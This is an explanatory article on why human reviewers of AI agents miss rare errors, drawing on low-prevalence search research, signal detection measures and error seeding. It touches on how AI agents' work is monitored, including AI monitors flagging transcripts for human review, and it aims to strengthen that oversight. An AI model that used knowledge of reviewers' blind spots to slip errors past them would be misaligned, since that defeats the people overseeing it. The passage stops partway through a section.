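# Why human reviewers miss rare errors by AI agents, and whether planting known errors helps

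## The task of checking an agent that seldom errs

People review the work of AI agents, which act on their own to do things like answer customers, change software or issue refunds, in order to stop mistakes before they do harm. Psychologists who study search have long known that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare than when it is common. Much of their research was motivated by airport baggage checks and medical imaging. Targets appear in well under 1% of cases in baggage checks and cancer screening, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers of an AI agent face a similar situation as the agent improves and its errors become rarer. One proposed countermeasure is to plant known errors among the real items, so that reviewers keep finding some and their employer can count how many they find.

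### The review queue

At an online shop's support desk, an agent might read each customer's message, look up the order and draft a reply or a refund. Software holds the draft in a queue until a person approves or rejects it. LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop*, a manual page for a toolkit for building agents, describes the mechanism. The software compares each proposed action with a set of rules. If the rules call for review, it saves the agent's state and halts until a person approves the action, edits it, rejects it with a comment or answers the agent directly. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* names payments, deletions and messages to outsiders as actions that need this oversight. A team that lets an agent write software can work the same way, with an engineer reading each proposed change before it enters the product.

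The errors in such a queue can look like good work. *CARE* (2026) examines a real support conversation in which the customer named one merchant, but the agent looked up and reported on an order from another. Such a reply may read normally, so a reviewer has to compare the order with what the customer wrote to catch the mistake. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, includes tasks where similar errors are possible. In one, the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although none of the agent's tools can issue a credit. In another, the agent must act on the right one of two similar customer accounts.

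Checking a draft is a search. The reviewer opens the order, reads the policy, perhaps looks at the customer's earlier messages, and at some point stops and approves. Researchers use the term *quitting threshold* for how long or how thoroughly a person searches before deciding that nothing is there. A reviewer can miss the wrong-merchant error by looking at the order and judging it fine, or by never opening the order.

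The share of an agent's work that people see varies enormously. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which rely primarily on human evaluation. At Anthropic, by contrast, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and people review about 50 of them, according to company figures reported in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). If the monitor works well, errors are more common among flagged items than in the agent's work as a whole, but a reviewer who sees only those items cannot catch errors the monitor missed. The discussion below assumes the simplest case, in which a reviewer sees every draft or a random sample of them.

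### What changes as the agent improves

*Prevalence* is the share of items in a stream that contain a target, which here means an error. It can be high even for an agent in live use. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that experts reviewed 13,615 consultations by one customer-support agent and found errors in 1,644 of them, or 12.07%. At that rate, a reviewer who checked 200 consultations a day would see about 24 that contain errors.

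If the error rate falls to 5% and the reviewer's instructions and workload stay the same, ten of the 200 drafts they check each day contain errors. At 0.2%, only two of the 1,000 drafts in a five-day week do. Most days then have no errors, and the reviewer could approve every draft that week and be right 99.8% of the time.

A better agent can still leave customers better off, even if the reviewer misses a larger share of its errors. An *escaped error* is a real error that passes review and takes effect. If a reviewer misses 20% of errors at the 5% rate, ten escape each week. If the same reviewer misses 40% at the 0.2% rate, fewer than one escapes (both shares are made up). But review now gives less protection against each error. This matters most where a single error is very damaging, such as a deleted database or a large payment to the wrong account, and where the organisation has let the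 agent do the work on the understanding that somebody is checking.

### Counting hits and misses

To describe how well a reviewer does, one needs two rates, and both come from a table of four counts. Suppose that in one week at the 5% rate the reviewer's decisions on 1,000 drafts come out like this:

| | Reviewer reports an error | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft has an error | 40 (caught) | 10 (missed) | 50 |
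| Draft has no error | 19 (false alarms) | 931 (rightly approved) | 950 |

The *catch rate*, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of errors that the reviewer reports. A reviewer who reports 40 of 50 errors has a catch rate of 80%. The *miss rate* is the share that the reviewer overlooks, here 10 of 50, or 20%, and the two rates always add up to 100%. A *false alarm* is a report of an error in an item that has none. The false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of clean drafts, not by the number of reports, so 19 false alarms in 950 clean drafts is a rate of 2%.

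The catch rate alone is not enough, since a reviewer who rejected every draft would have a catch rate of 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception and later applied to medical diagnosis and industrial inspection, separately measures how well a reviewer can tell bad drafts from clean ones and how readily they report an error. The theory assumes that every draft gives the reviewer some evidence of an error. Drafts with errors give more on average, but the amount varies, so a clean draft with a strange-looking order can seem more suspicious than a bad draft with a tidy one. The reviewer sets a threshold and reports any draft with evidence above it.

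*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer can tell items with a target from items without one: the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, written c, is how much evidence the reviewer wants before reporting a target. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

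H is the catch rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution, a standard spreadsheet function that turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A proportion of 50% becomes 0, higher proportions become positive, and lower ones become negative.

For the week in the table, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.02) is −2.05. Sensitivity is therefore 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9, and the criterion is −½(0.84 − 2.05), or about 0.6. A criterion of zero would put the line where faulty and clean drafts are equally likely to produce evidence of that strength. This reviewer's criterion is positive, which means they lean towards approving and make fewer reports, both right and wrong, than they would at zero.

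Suppose that in a later week, again with 50 errors, the same reviewer catches only 30, so the catch rate drops from 80% to 60%. This could happen in at least two ways. If false alarms have also fallen, from 19 to 4, then d′ is still 2.9 and c has doubled to 1.2. The reviewer can tell good drafts from bad ones as well as before but wants more evidence before objecting. If false alarms have instead risen to 68, then c is still 0.6 and d′ has fallen to 1.7, so the reviewer has become worse at telling good drafts from bad ones.

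The remedy depends on whether the reviewer's criterion or sensitivity has changed. A reviewer who has grown reluctant to object may need a reason to object more readily, while one who can no longer tell errors from correct work may need a better view of the order record, or a break. Stanislaw and Todorov mention that factory inspectors often detect fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. The usual cause is a change in the criterion, and remedies for that would fail if the cause were lower sensitivity.

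### When there is little to count

Both formulas have limits, and rare errors make all of them worse. The formulas separate d′ from c cleanly only if the evidence from faulty and clean drafts follows two normal distributions of equal spread. Yes-or-no decisions alone cannot show whether it does, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread "particularly suspect".

In a week with two errors, the catch rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and z is infinite at 0% and 100%. One standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of faulty items and to the number of clean items. A reviewer who caught both errors then gets a catch rate of 2.5 out of 3, or 83%, and one who caught neither gets 17%. With so few errors, the correction affects the result about as much as the reviewer's performance does. Luck also affects the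 result. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run will catch both in 64% of such weeks, and one who catches 60% will do so in 36%.

False alarms have a similar floor. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a false alarm rate that starts close to zero has little room to fall, so a stricter criterion looks the same as a loss of sensitivity.

All this requires a completed table, which nobody can produce in a working queue because a missed error is recorded the same way as a correct approval. The manager knows how many drafts the reviewer reported and how many the reviewer approved. The ten misses in the example are among the 941 approvals, and they are discovered only if a customer complains or a second person checks the approved drafts.

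Yet organisations need to know how often human review succeeds. *READY or Not* (2026) treats the share of cases sent to people as a quantity to calculate before deploying an agent, and the calculation requires an assumed success rate for human review. Lowering the assumed rate from 90% to 80% raised the average share by 23 percentage points.

### Rarity, time on watch and trust

People who worry about inattentive reviewers tend to conflate three problems that all lead to missed errors but have different causes.

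The *low-prevalence effect* is the rise in the miss rate when targets become rare. It depends on the mix of items under review, can be large, and can occur even when the reviewer is not tired or bored. Caruso and colleagues attribute it mainly to a stricter criterion for reporting a target, with no consistent change in sensitivity.

The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection as monitoring goes on. Researchers began studying it systematically in the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers hunting submarines missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter in the book *Workload Transition*, the decline is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. Queue work is closer to search than to keeping watch, because a draft refund stays on the screen until the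 reviewer decides, whereas a missed radar blip vanishes.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less because it has been reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes the usual definition, in which a person monitors an automated system less often than they should and failures follow. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) finds that complacency arises when other tasks compete for the person's attention, that experts are prone to it as well as novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes the same pattern in people who oversee AI agents.

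The vigilance decrement, the low-prevalence effect and automation complacency differ in what would reduce them. Shorter shifts would help against the vigilance decrement but should do little about misses that come from rarity alone. More frequent errors would counter the low-prevalence effect even if shifts stayed the same length. If a new trainee wrote the drafts and made the same errors at the same rate, automation complacency would disappear, but the errors would be just as rare.

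Low prevalence, declining vigilance and complacency overlap in practice. Rare signals are harder to keep watching for, so prevalence also affects vigilance. Researchers have tried to separate these two by mixing a common target and a rare one in a single session, so that the searcher is equally alert for both. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* notes that people generally still miss a larger share of the rare targets. Rarity and complacency are harder to separate when people review an agent's work, because an improvement that makes errors rarer also gives the reviewer good reason to trust the agent.

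### Seeded errors

A *seeded error*, or *seed*, is a known error that somebody plants in a review queue and presents as ordinary work. Airports use a similar method called threat image projection, in which software inserts stored images of weapons or bombs into X-rays of real baggage. Laboratory researchers use "probe trials", as in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Seeds are meant to keep reviewers alert by raising the *seen prevalence*, the share of items with an error, whether planted or real. Ten seeds a day among 200 real drafts (a *seed ratio*, s/N, of 10/200) would raise it from 0.2% to about 5%, as if the agent had never improved. Seeds also make it possible to measure what share of them a reviewer misses, because whoever planted them knows how many there were and can count the ones the reviewer approved.

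## How much the miss rate rises when targets are rare

Radiologists were the first to worry that rarity itself makes people miss things, but most later work builds on an experiment by the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, published as *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers searched arrays of objects that somewhat resembled X-rays of baggage. When half of the arrays contained a target, they missed 7% of the targets. They missed 16% when 10% of the arrays did, and 30% when 1% did. False alarms were negligible throughout.

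Two years later Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults at Duke University. Each display showed 3 to 18 grey, slightly blurred objects, such as toys, birds and clothes, and people had to say whether one of them was a tool. Each person judged 200 displays at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%. Before each set, the researchers told people whether tools would be common or rare and warned them not to answer "no" automatically. Half of the volunteers, like those in 2005, could not change an answer after giving it. That half missed 10% of the tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% prevalence and 31% at 2% prevalence, which is close to the earlier result.

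The other ten volunteers could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Their miss rates before corrections were similar to the first group's. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10% of targets, differences small enough to be chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often notice the rare target a moment after pressing the wrong key. They doubted that rarity explains many misses in slower work, since a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image and their volunteers spent less than three seconds on a display. The objection is fair, but ten people is a small group and 10% is still more than twice 4%. Answering it required testing radiologists at work.

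### Professionals at work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, did this with mammograms (breast X-rays). They took 100 old cases, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and gave them fictitious names and record numbers. Over nine months they added these cases to the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital, an early example of seeding. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file an abnormal report on it, and none reported having recognised one. The cases were added slowly enough that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

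Nine months after the last planted case, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing that it was a test. The radiologists had missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but the six readers missed 12% of the same cancers in the test, where half of the cases had cancer. Most of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were not especially hard to see. All six readers found seven of them in the test, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

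The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since one was real work and the other was plainly an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made people more careful in the clinic, where they believed patients depended on them. They also explain why nobody can run the ideal experiment. Radiologists would notice at once if even 10% of the women they screened had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal mammograms.

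The false alarm rates don't quite fit the simplest explanation, that the radiologists only wanted more evidence before reporting a cancer in the clinic. They raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases in the test and 20% in the clinic, a modest drop that could be chance. The four rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 in the test and 1.4 in the clinic. So the radiologists may also have been somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic, for reasons that could have nothing to do with rarity. But each clinic rate is based on only 50 readings, too few to be sure.

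The researchers chose the cases for the study, so 30% isn't the hospital's true miss rate either. Some of the cases were mammograms that a radiologist had passed as normal a year or two before another scan revealed the cancer. Wolfe makes this point about selection in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, and estimates that rarity might account for about half of the cancers that screening misses.

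In earlier laboratory work with radiologists, Gur and colleagues (2003) varied prevalence and found no change in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a reader ranks diseased images above healthy ones. A reader can miss many more cancers without any change in this measure, because it doesn't depend on how suspicious an image must look before the reader calls it diseased. When Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence as one would expect if readers had adopted a stricter criterion. Evans and colleagues therefore consider the 2003 result compatible with their own.

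Evidence from other professions also suggests that training does not make people immune to the prevalence effect. A 2011 study by Evans and colleagues found the effect in cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical smears. Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners in 2013, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* counts these screeners among the professionals who are susceptible.

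### Targets rarer than one in a thousand

To show someone 20 targets at a prevalence of 0.1%, a researcher needs 20,000 images. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for contraband in simulated X-rays of hand luggage. Of the game's 78 prohibited items, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players missed 73% of these very rare items but only 8% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. That gap is far larger than in any of the laboratory experiments.

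Detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. This relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation. iHLS's *Rare Prohibited Items Harder to Detect by Airport Screening* notes that the analysis used "elite" players, who had already seen examples of all 78 items. However, they were not professional screeners, and missing a bomb in the game had no real-world consequences.

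The 27% comes from a commercial game and not a controlled experiment, so the rare items may also have been harder to recognise, which would exaggerate the effect of rarity. Players who hardly ever saw a stick of dynamite also still saw plenty of other contraband, so the figure describes a rare *kind* of target among more common ones. Mitroff thinks many real searches are like this. Cancer may be present in about 1% of mammograms, but a particular sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. Reviewers would be in a similar position if an agent made some kinds of error much less often than others.

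### Moving scenes and continuous watching

In all of these studies people searched still images, and in most they could take as long as they liked. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) instead showed volunteers clips from dashboard cameras that lasted a third of a second. The volunteers, licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 recruited online, said whether each clip showed a hazard that would need a response, such as a braking car or an animal on the road. In the first experiment, 16 people did this once with hazards in half of the clips and once with hazards in 4%. They missed 18.2% of the hazards when these were common and 39.7% when they were rare. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%.

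Kosovicheva and colleagues then changed one thing at a time, with new volunteers for each experiment. They gave one group a key for correcting answers, as Fleck and Mitroff had done, but this time the effect remained: people missed 18.0% of common hazards and 34.1% of rare ones. So mistaken key presses cannot be the general explanation. Another group got no feedback on their answers after each clip, and the effect nearly disappeared. They missed 23.6% of common hazards and 26.6% of rare ones.

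The last experiment in the series is the most relevant to real jobs because it compared two low prevalence levels. At 10% prevalence people missed 36.6% of the hazards, and at 1% they missed 56.9%. Half of the 32 participants had read a warning that people often overlook rare events and an instruction to look out for them, but this made no significant difference. The 1% figure is rough because each person saw only five hazards among 500 clips, so a single miss changed their score by 20 percentage points.

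There is less evidence on continuous watching, where targets come and go and people don't make a separate decision about each image. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, had people watch 8 to 20 grey disks that kept fading and brightening, and report any disk that stayed faint for too long. They found a low-prevalence effect when they compared target probabilities of 25% and 75%, but a 25% probability is not rare. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports a more lifelike simulation of video surveillance with several cameras, in which people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours. Some of those misses may be due to the vigilance decrement rather than rarity, since two hours is more than enough time for it to set in.

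Researchers have found the effect in many other searches. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists studies of searches for letters, skin lesions and even a horizontal line among vertical ones, which people can normally spot with little effort.

### The overall size

The miss rates are easier to compare side by side. The last column gives the rise in percentage points.

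| Search | Missed at the higher prevalence | Missed at the lower prevalence | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock baggage (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) | 7% (at 50%) | 30% (at 1%) | 23 |
| Tools (Fleck and Mitroff) | 10% (at 50%) | 31% (at 2%) | 21 |
| Tools, answers correctable (Fleck and Mitroff) | 4% (at 50%) | 10% (at 2%) | 6 |
| Mammograms (Evans and colleagues) | 12% (at 50%) | 30% (at about 1%) | 18 |
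| Road hazards (Kosovicheva and colleagues) | 18% (at 50%) | 40% (at 4%) | 22 |
| Road hazards, no feedback (Kosovicheva and colleagues) | 24% (at 50%) | 27% (at 4%) | 3 |
| Road hazards, rarer (Kosovicheva and colleagues) | 37% (at 10%) | 57% (at 1%) | 20 |

In five of the seven comparisons, the miss rate rose by 18 to 23 percentage points, even though the miss rates at the higher prevalence ranged from 7% to 37%. Some of this regularity must be luck, because the experiments used different prevalence levels. Still, "about 20 more misses in every 100 targets" seems a better rule of thumb than "two to four times as many", because the ratio depends heavily on how hard the targets were to find in the first place. The two exceptions show that details of the task can shrink the effect to almost nothing.

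Real reviewers don't start from a queue in which half of the items are bad, so the comparisons that begin at 10% are more relevant. When the share of items containing a target fell from 10% to 1%, the miss rate rose by 14 percentage points in the 2005 experiment and by 20 points with road hazards. In Fleck and Mitroff's search for tools, it rose by 12 points when the share fell from 10% to 2%. A good deal of the rise therefore comes after targets are already uncommon.

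Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, measure the effect by the change in criterion. Horowitz's *Prevalence in visual search* (2017), the first on this question, pooled 37 effects from 13 publications. It confirmed that the effect is robust and that the criterion changes while sensitivity does not. Caruso and colleagues have since pooled 62 effects from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of 1–30% with one of 40–60%. They found that the criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), where the standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other. If criteria follow a normal distribution, the average person searching for rare targets is stricter than about 96% of people searching for common ones.

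The formulas for d′ and c show how a stricter criterion, measured in standard deviations, raises the miss rate. Together they give z(H) = d′/2 − c, where H is the catch rate. In the first road-hazard experiment, d′ was 2.31 and c was 0.24 when hazards were common, so z(H) was about 0.92, which means people caught 82% of the hazards and missed 18%. When hazards were rare, c rose to 0.99. If d′ had stayed the same, z(H) would have dropped to about 0.17 and people would have missed 43% of the hazards. But d′ was slightly higher, at 2.53, and they missed just under 40%.

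The shift varies widely around its average of 1.80 standard deviations. Caruso and colleagues calculate that the shift in a new study could plausibly range from 0.1 to 3.5 standard deviations, so researchers can predict its direction but not its size. Shifts were larger when the gap in prevalence was larger, by roughly half a standard deviation for every ten percentage points. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, so the true average may be below 1.80. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects had enough data to include.

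### What the experiments leave open

The rarest targets are the least studied. Most of the "low" conditions in the meta-analysis lie between 2% and 5%, and few are below 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening mammography finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, and errors would be rarer still for an agent that makes one in 0.2% of its drafts. The phone game suggests that misses keep rising at such low rates, but it is a single dataset with the problems already described, so it can't support a precise estimate of the miss rate.

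Most of the searchers were also students or online volunteers with nothing at stake. Experts who care about the outcome may miss fewer targets overall, but the mammographers' miss rate rose by 18 points, close to the students' rise. Caruso and colleagues also found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the criterion shifts, but experiments with professionals are scarce, so a difference could still exist.

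Feedback is a more serious reason to doubt that laboratory figures carry over to ordinary work. In many experiments, people learn after every image whether they were right, which is rare in real jobs. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts further with such feedback, and they suspect that these experiments overestimate the effect in everyday searches. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still saw the miss rate triple.

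## Why rare targets are missed

When targets are rare, people might miss them because they want more evidence before reporting one, stop looking sooner, or press the "no" key out of habit. Most researchers now think that people both want more evidence and stop sooner, and that habitual key presses matter less.

### Two thresholds

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) describes a search as a loop. The searcher picks an item and judges it. If the evidence that it is a target exceeds the criterion, the searcher reports a target and the search ends. Otherwise the searcher picks another item or gives up. A quitting signal grows as the search goes on, and when it reaches the quitting threshold, the searcher reports that there is no target.

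In this model, rarity raises the criterion, so a person can look straight at a target and dismiss it. It also lowers the quitting threshold, so more searches end before the person gets to the target.

Wolfe and Van Wert tested whether people miss rare targets simply because answering "no" hundreds of times in a row makes them fast and careless. If so, answering "yes" almost every time should have the same effect. The researchers put targets in 98% of simulated bags. People raised more false alarms, but their "yes" answers were no faster, and their rare "no" answers became much slower. In a second experiment, prevalence rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The criterion and the time people took to say "no" followed the wave, while sensitivity and the time to say "yes" did not. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that a change in one overall criterion could not explain the results.

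Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of early quitting. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, had students look for a letter T in displays of 24 items, the rest of which were slightly distorted Ls. When people could search for as long as they liked, the results were:

| Prevalence | Items inspected (of 24) | Time before a correct "no" | Targets missed |
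|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.9 | 8.7 seconds | 18% |
| 50% | 9.6 | 7.0 seconds | 33% |
| 10% | 7.3 | 5.4 seconds | 56% |

Professionals also stop searching before they have looked everywhere. For more than a third of the cancers that radiologists miss, their eyes never land on the area around the cancer, according to eye-tracking work cited in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*.

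Peltier and Becker also found that people who stop searching without finding a target sometimes guess "yes", whereas the model assumes they always answer "no". On some trials, they removed the display after five fixations (pauses of the eye), when people had inspected only about three of the 24 items, and asked for an answer. People said "yes" to 6% of the displays without a target at 10% prevalence, 34% at 50% and 68% at 90%. These guesses were fairly sensible, since the chance that a target remained (each item's chance of being the target multiplied by the number of items still unseen) was roughly 9%, 44% and 78%. So prevalence also affects how people answer when they stop before seeing everything, and a hurried reviewer who has read half the record behind a good agent's draft will probably approve it.

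### How strict a reviewer ought to be

A stricter criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a reviewer wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, and a draft gives them evidence x of an error. Reporting the draft does harm only if it is clean, and approving it does harm only if it is faulty. The reviewer should therefore report it when

P(faulty | x) × cost of a miss > P(clean | x) × cost of a false alarm.

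Let p be the prevalence of errors. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the draft is faulty are p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often faulty drafts than clean ones produce evidence x. The rule then becomes: report when the likelihood ratio exceeds

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

With signal detection theory's two normal distributions of equal spread, and zero halfway between their averages, the likelihood ratio works out as e raised to the power d′x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives d′x > ln β, so the ideal criterion is

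c = ln β / d′, where ln β = ln[(1 − p)/p] + ln(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

The first term depends only on how rare errors are and the second only on what mistakes cost. For a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.5, the formula gives these results:

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Ideal c | Errors missed | Clean drafts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
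| 10% | 1 | 0.88 | 36% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.84 | 72% | 0.1% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 2.49 | 89% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 11% | 11% |

A reviewer can miss 72% of errors without being negligent. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drafts are faulty. The strict reviewer misses 72 errors and raises ten false alarms, making 82 mistakes in all. A reviewer who keeps the criterion at zero misses only 11 errors but raises about 1,050 false alarms. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the strict reviewer does far better.

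If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the extra harm exactly offsets the rarity and the ideal criterion returns to zero. The strict reviewer's mistakes then do as much harm as about 7,200 false alarms, and the lenient reviewer's as much as about 2,100. A ratio of 99 is plausible. If a false alarm takes up five minutes of a colleague's time, a miss would have to do as much harm as losing about eight hours of it, and a large payment to the wrong account could easily do more.

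### How far people actually shift

Published catch rates and false-alarm rates allow a comparison with this ideal. The table covers three searches, with the criterion at 50% prevalence, the criterion when targets were rare, and the ideal for rare targets if both mistakes cost the same. (At 50% prevalence, that ideal is always zero.)

| Search | c at 50% | c when rare | Ideal c when rare |
|---|---|---|---|
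| Tools, 2% (Fleck and Mitroff) | 0.59 | 1.37 | 1.04 |
| Road hazards, 4% (Kosovicheva and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| T among Ls, 10% (Peltier and Becker) | 0.41 | 1.17 | 1.07 |

The criterion rose by 0.75 to 0.78 in all three searches, which is 60% to 75% of the ideal rise. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015) report in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* that people also typically place their criterion suboptimally when deciding whether they have seen something before. The researchers think the simplest explanation is that people rely too heavily on their own memory, however faulty it is.

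But people in all three searches were already stricter than the ideal at 50% prevalence, so an incomplete shift still took them roughly to where an ideal searcher would be if misses and false alarms were equally bad. Treating them as equally bad may be reasonable for a student looking for a letter T. It's more worrying in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, because they had asked people to treat the task like airport security and told them it was imperative not to miss a tool.

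These figures are rough because they come from group averages. The tool searchers also raised only about six false alarms in total at 2% prevalence, so the estimate of their criterion could easily be off. The formula for c also can't separate the two thresholds. Someone who quits early finds fewer targets and has fewer chances to mistake a harmless item for one, which the formula partly counts as a stricter criterion. People may therefore demand less evidence for each item than these values suggest.

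The low prevalence effect shrinks when a miss has worse consequences for the searcher, as the formula implies. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota describe two examples in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In one study, people earned money for correct answers and lost it for missed targets, and the effect shrank. In another, it shrank when the rare targets carried the highest rewards.

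In their own experiments, they tried to do the same without money, with mixed results. Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced the effect in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers in mammograms. Untrained volunteers did miss fewer cancers after reading about the task's medical importance.

### Cures that failed

Attempts to eliminate the effect also test explanations of it. If people miss rare targets because they are already about to press the "no" key, letting them correct their answers should eliminate the effect. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment it nearly did, and 94% of the corrections reversed a miss. The timing of the answers also supports this explanation. Answers leading up to a miss were 231 milliseconds faster than those leading up to a hit, and people slowed down by 161 milliseconds after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

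Two years later, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009), which found what its title states. A correction key did not remove the effect in the road-hazard experiments either. Slips of the finger do happen, but they probably account for most of the effect only when a target is obvious once seen, like a hammer among birds and clothes. An undo button on a review screen would be easy to add and would catch some errors, but it can't help a reviewer who never noticed anything wrong.

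Making people slow down has also had disappointing results. Wolfe and colleagues gave searchers "speeding tickets" for answering too fast, but miss rates stayed high. Fleck and Mitroff suggested several possible reasons. For example, monitoring one's own speed competes with the search, and people can satisfy the rule by waiting a moment before they start looking. Rich and colleagues (2008) later studied forced delays, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the results. Kunar and colleagues list the study among the failures, whereas Caruso and colleagues cite it as evidence that delay can reduce the shift in criterion. Both could be right if delay reduces the effect without eliminating it.

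Dividing the display into parts, in space or in time, gave people less to search at once but also did little to help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists further remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, such as adding common targets to the search for rare ones and putting several targets in one display. Only one of the manipulations, which involved feedback, improved the detection of rare targets.

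Older adults show a smaller effect, and Kunar and colleagues report that this is because they search longer before quitting. The contrast with the speeding tickets suggests that extra time helps when people spend it searching.

Taylor and colleagues (2022) removed the decision to quit by asking people to pick the item that looked most like the target, whether or not the target was there. Because nobody has to decide that the target is absent, "no" can't become a habitual answer and people have less reason to stop early. This similarity search did reduce the effect, but real searches have to end in a decision. A support desk, for example, can't hold back the most suspicious sentence of every draft. When Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025) tested a two-stage version in which people also had to make the yes-or-no decision, the effect came back. Similarity search therefore seems to postpone the problem,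 though it may still help people look at more of the display.

### Feedback

Only one remedy from 2007 worked. It gave people short bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned after each answer whether they were right. In the long stretches between bursts, targets were rare and people got no feedback, but they stayed more willing to report targets and also raised more false alarms. According to Caruso and colleagues, people used the bursts to judge how common targets were in general, because they had reliable information only then.

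If that is right, feedback on a stream of rare targets should have the opposite effect, since it keeps confirming that nothing was there. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues supports this. Feedback after every trial added 0.97 standard deviations to the shift towards a stricter criterion (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86), more than half the average shift of 1.80. From these figures, the shift without feedback should be between about 0.8 and 1.8, which is smaller than with feedback but not zero.

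The wide interval calls for some caution. Caruso and colleagues also ran 24 regressions, of which two were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. But feedback was their main hypothesis from the start, so they did not single it out after seeing the results. A more serious problem is that they compared different studies, and those with feedback may differ from those without it in other ways.

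Experiments that vary only the feedback mostly agree with the meta-analysis. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 106 people searched for a T among Ls with feedback and missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. Another 98 people searched without feedback. Prevalence had no reliable effect on their misses or on how long they searched empty displays, but they raised more false alarms when targets were rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe similar results in other tasks. Without feedback, rarity did not significantly shift the criterion for novices or experts looking for cancerous blood cells, and it did not make people worse at spotting mismatched faces.

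### When a category widens

Cox's false alarms resemble a finding by Levari and colleagues (2018) that at first seems to contradict the low-prevalence effect. They found that people widen a category as examples of it become rare, and named this *prevalence-induced concept change*. In one experiment, they showed people coloured dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. As the share of blue dots gradually fell from 50% to 6%, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether proposed experiments were unethical.

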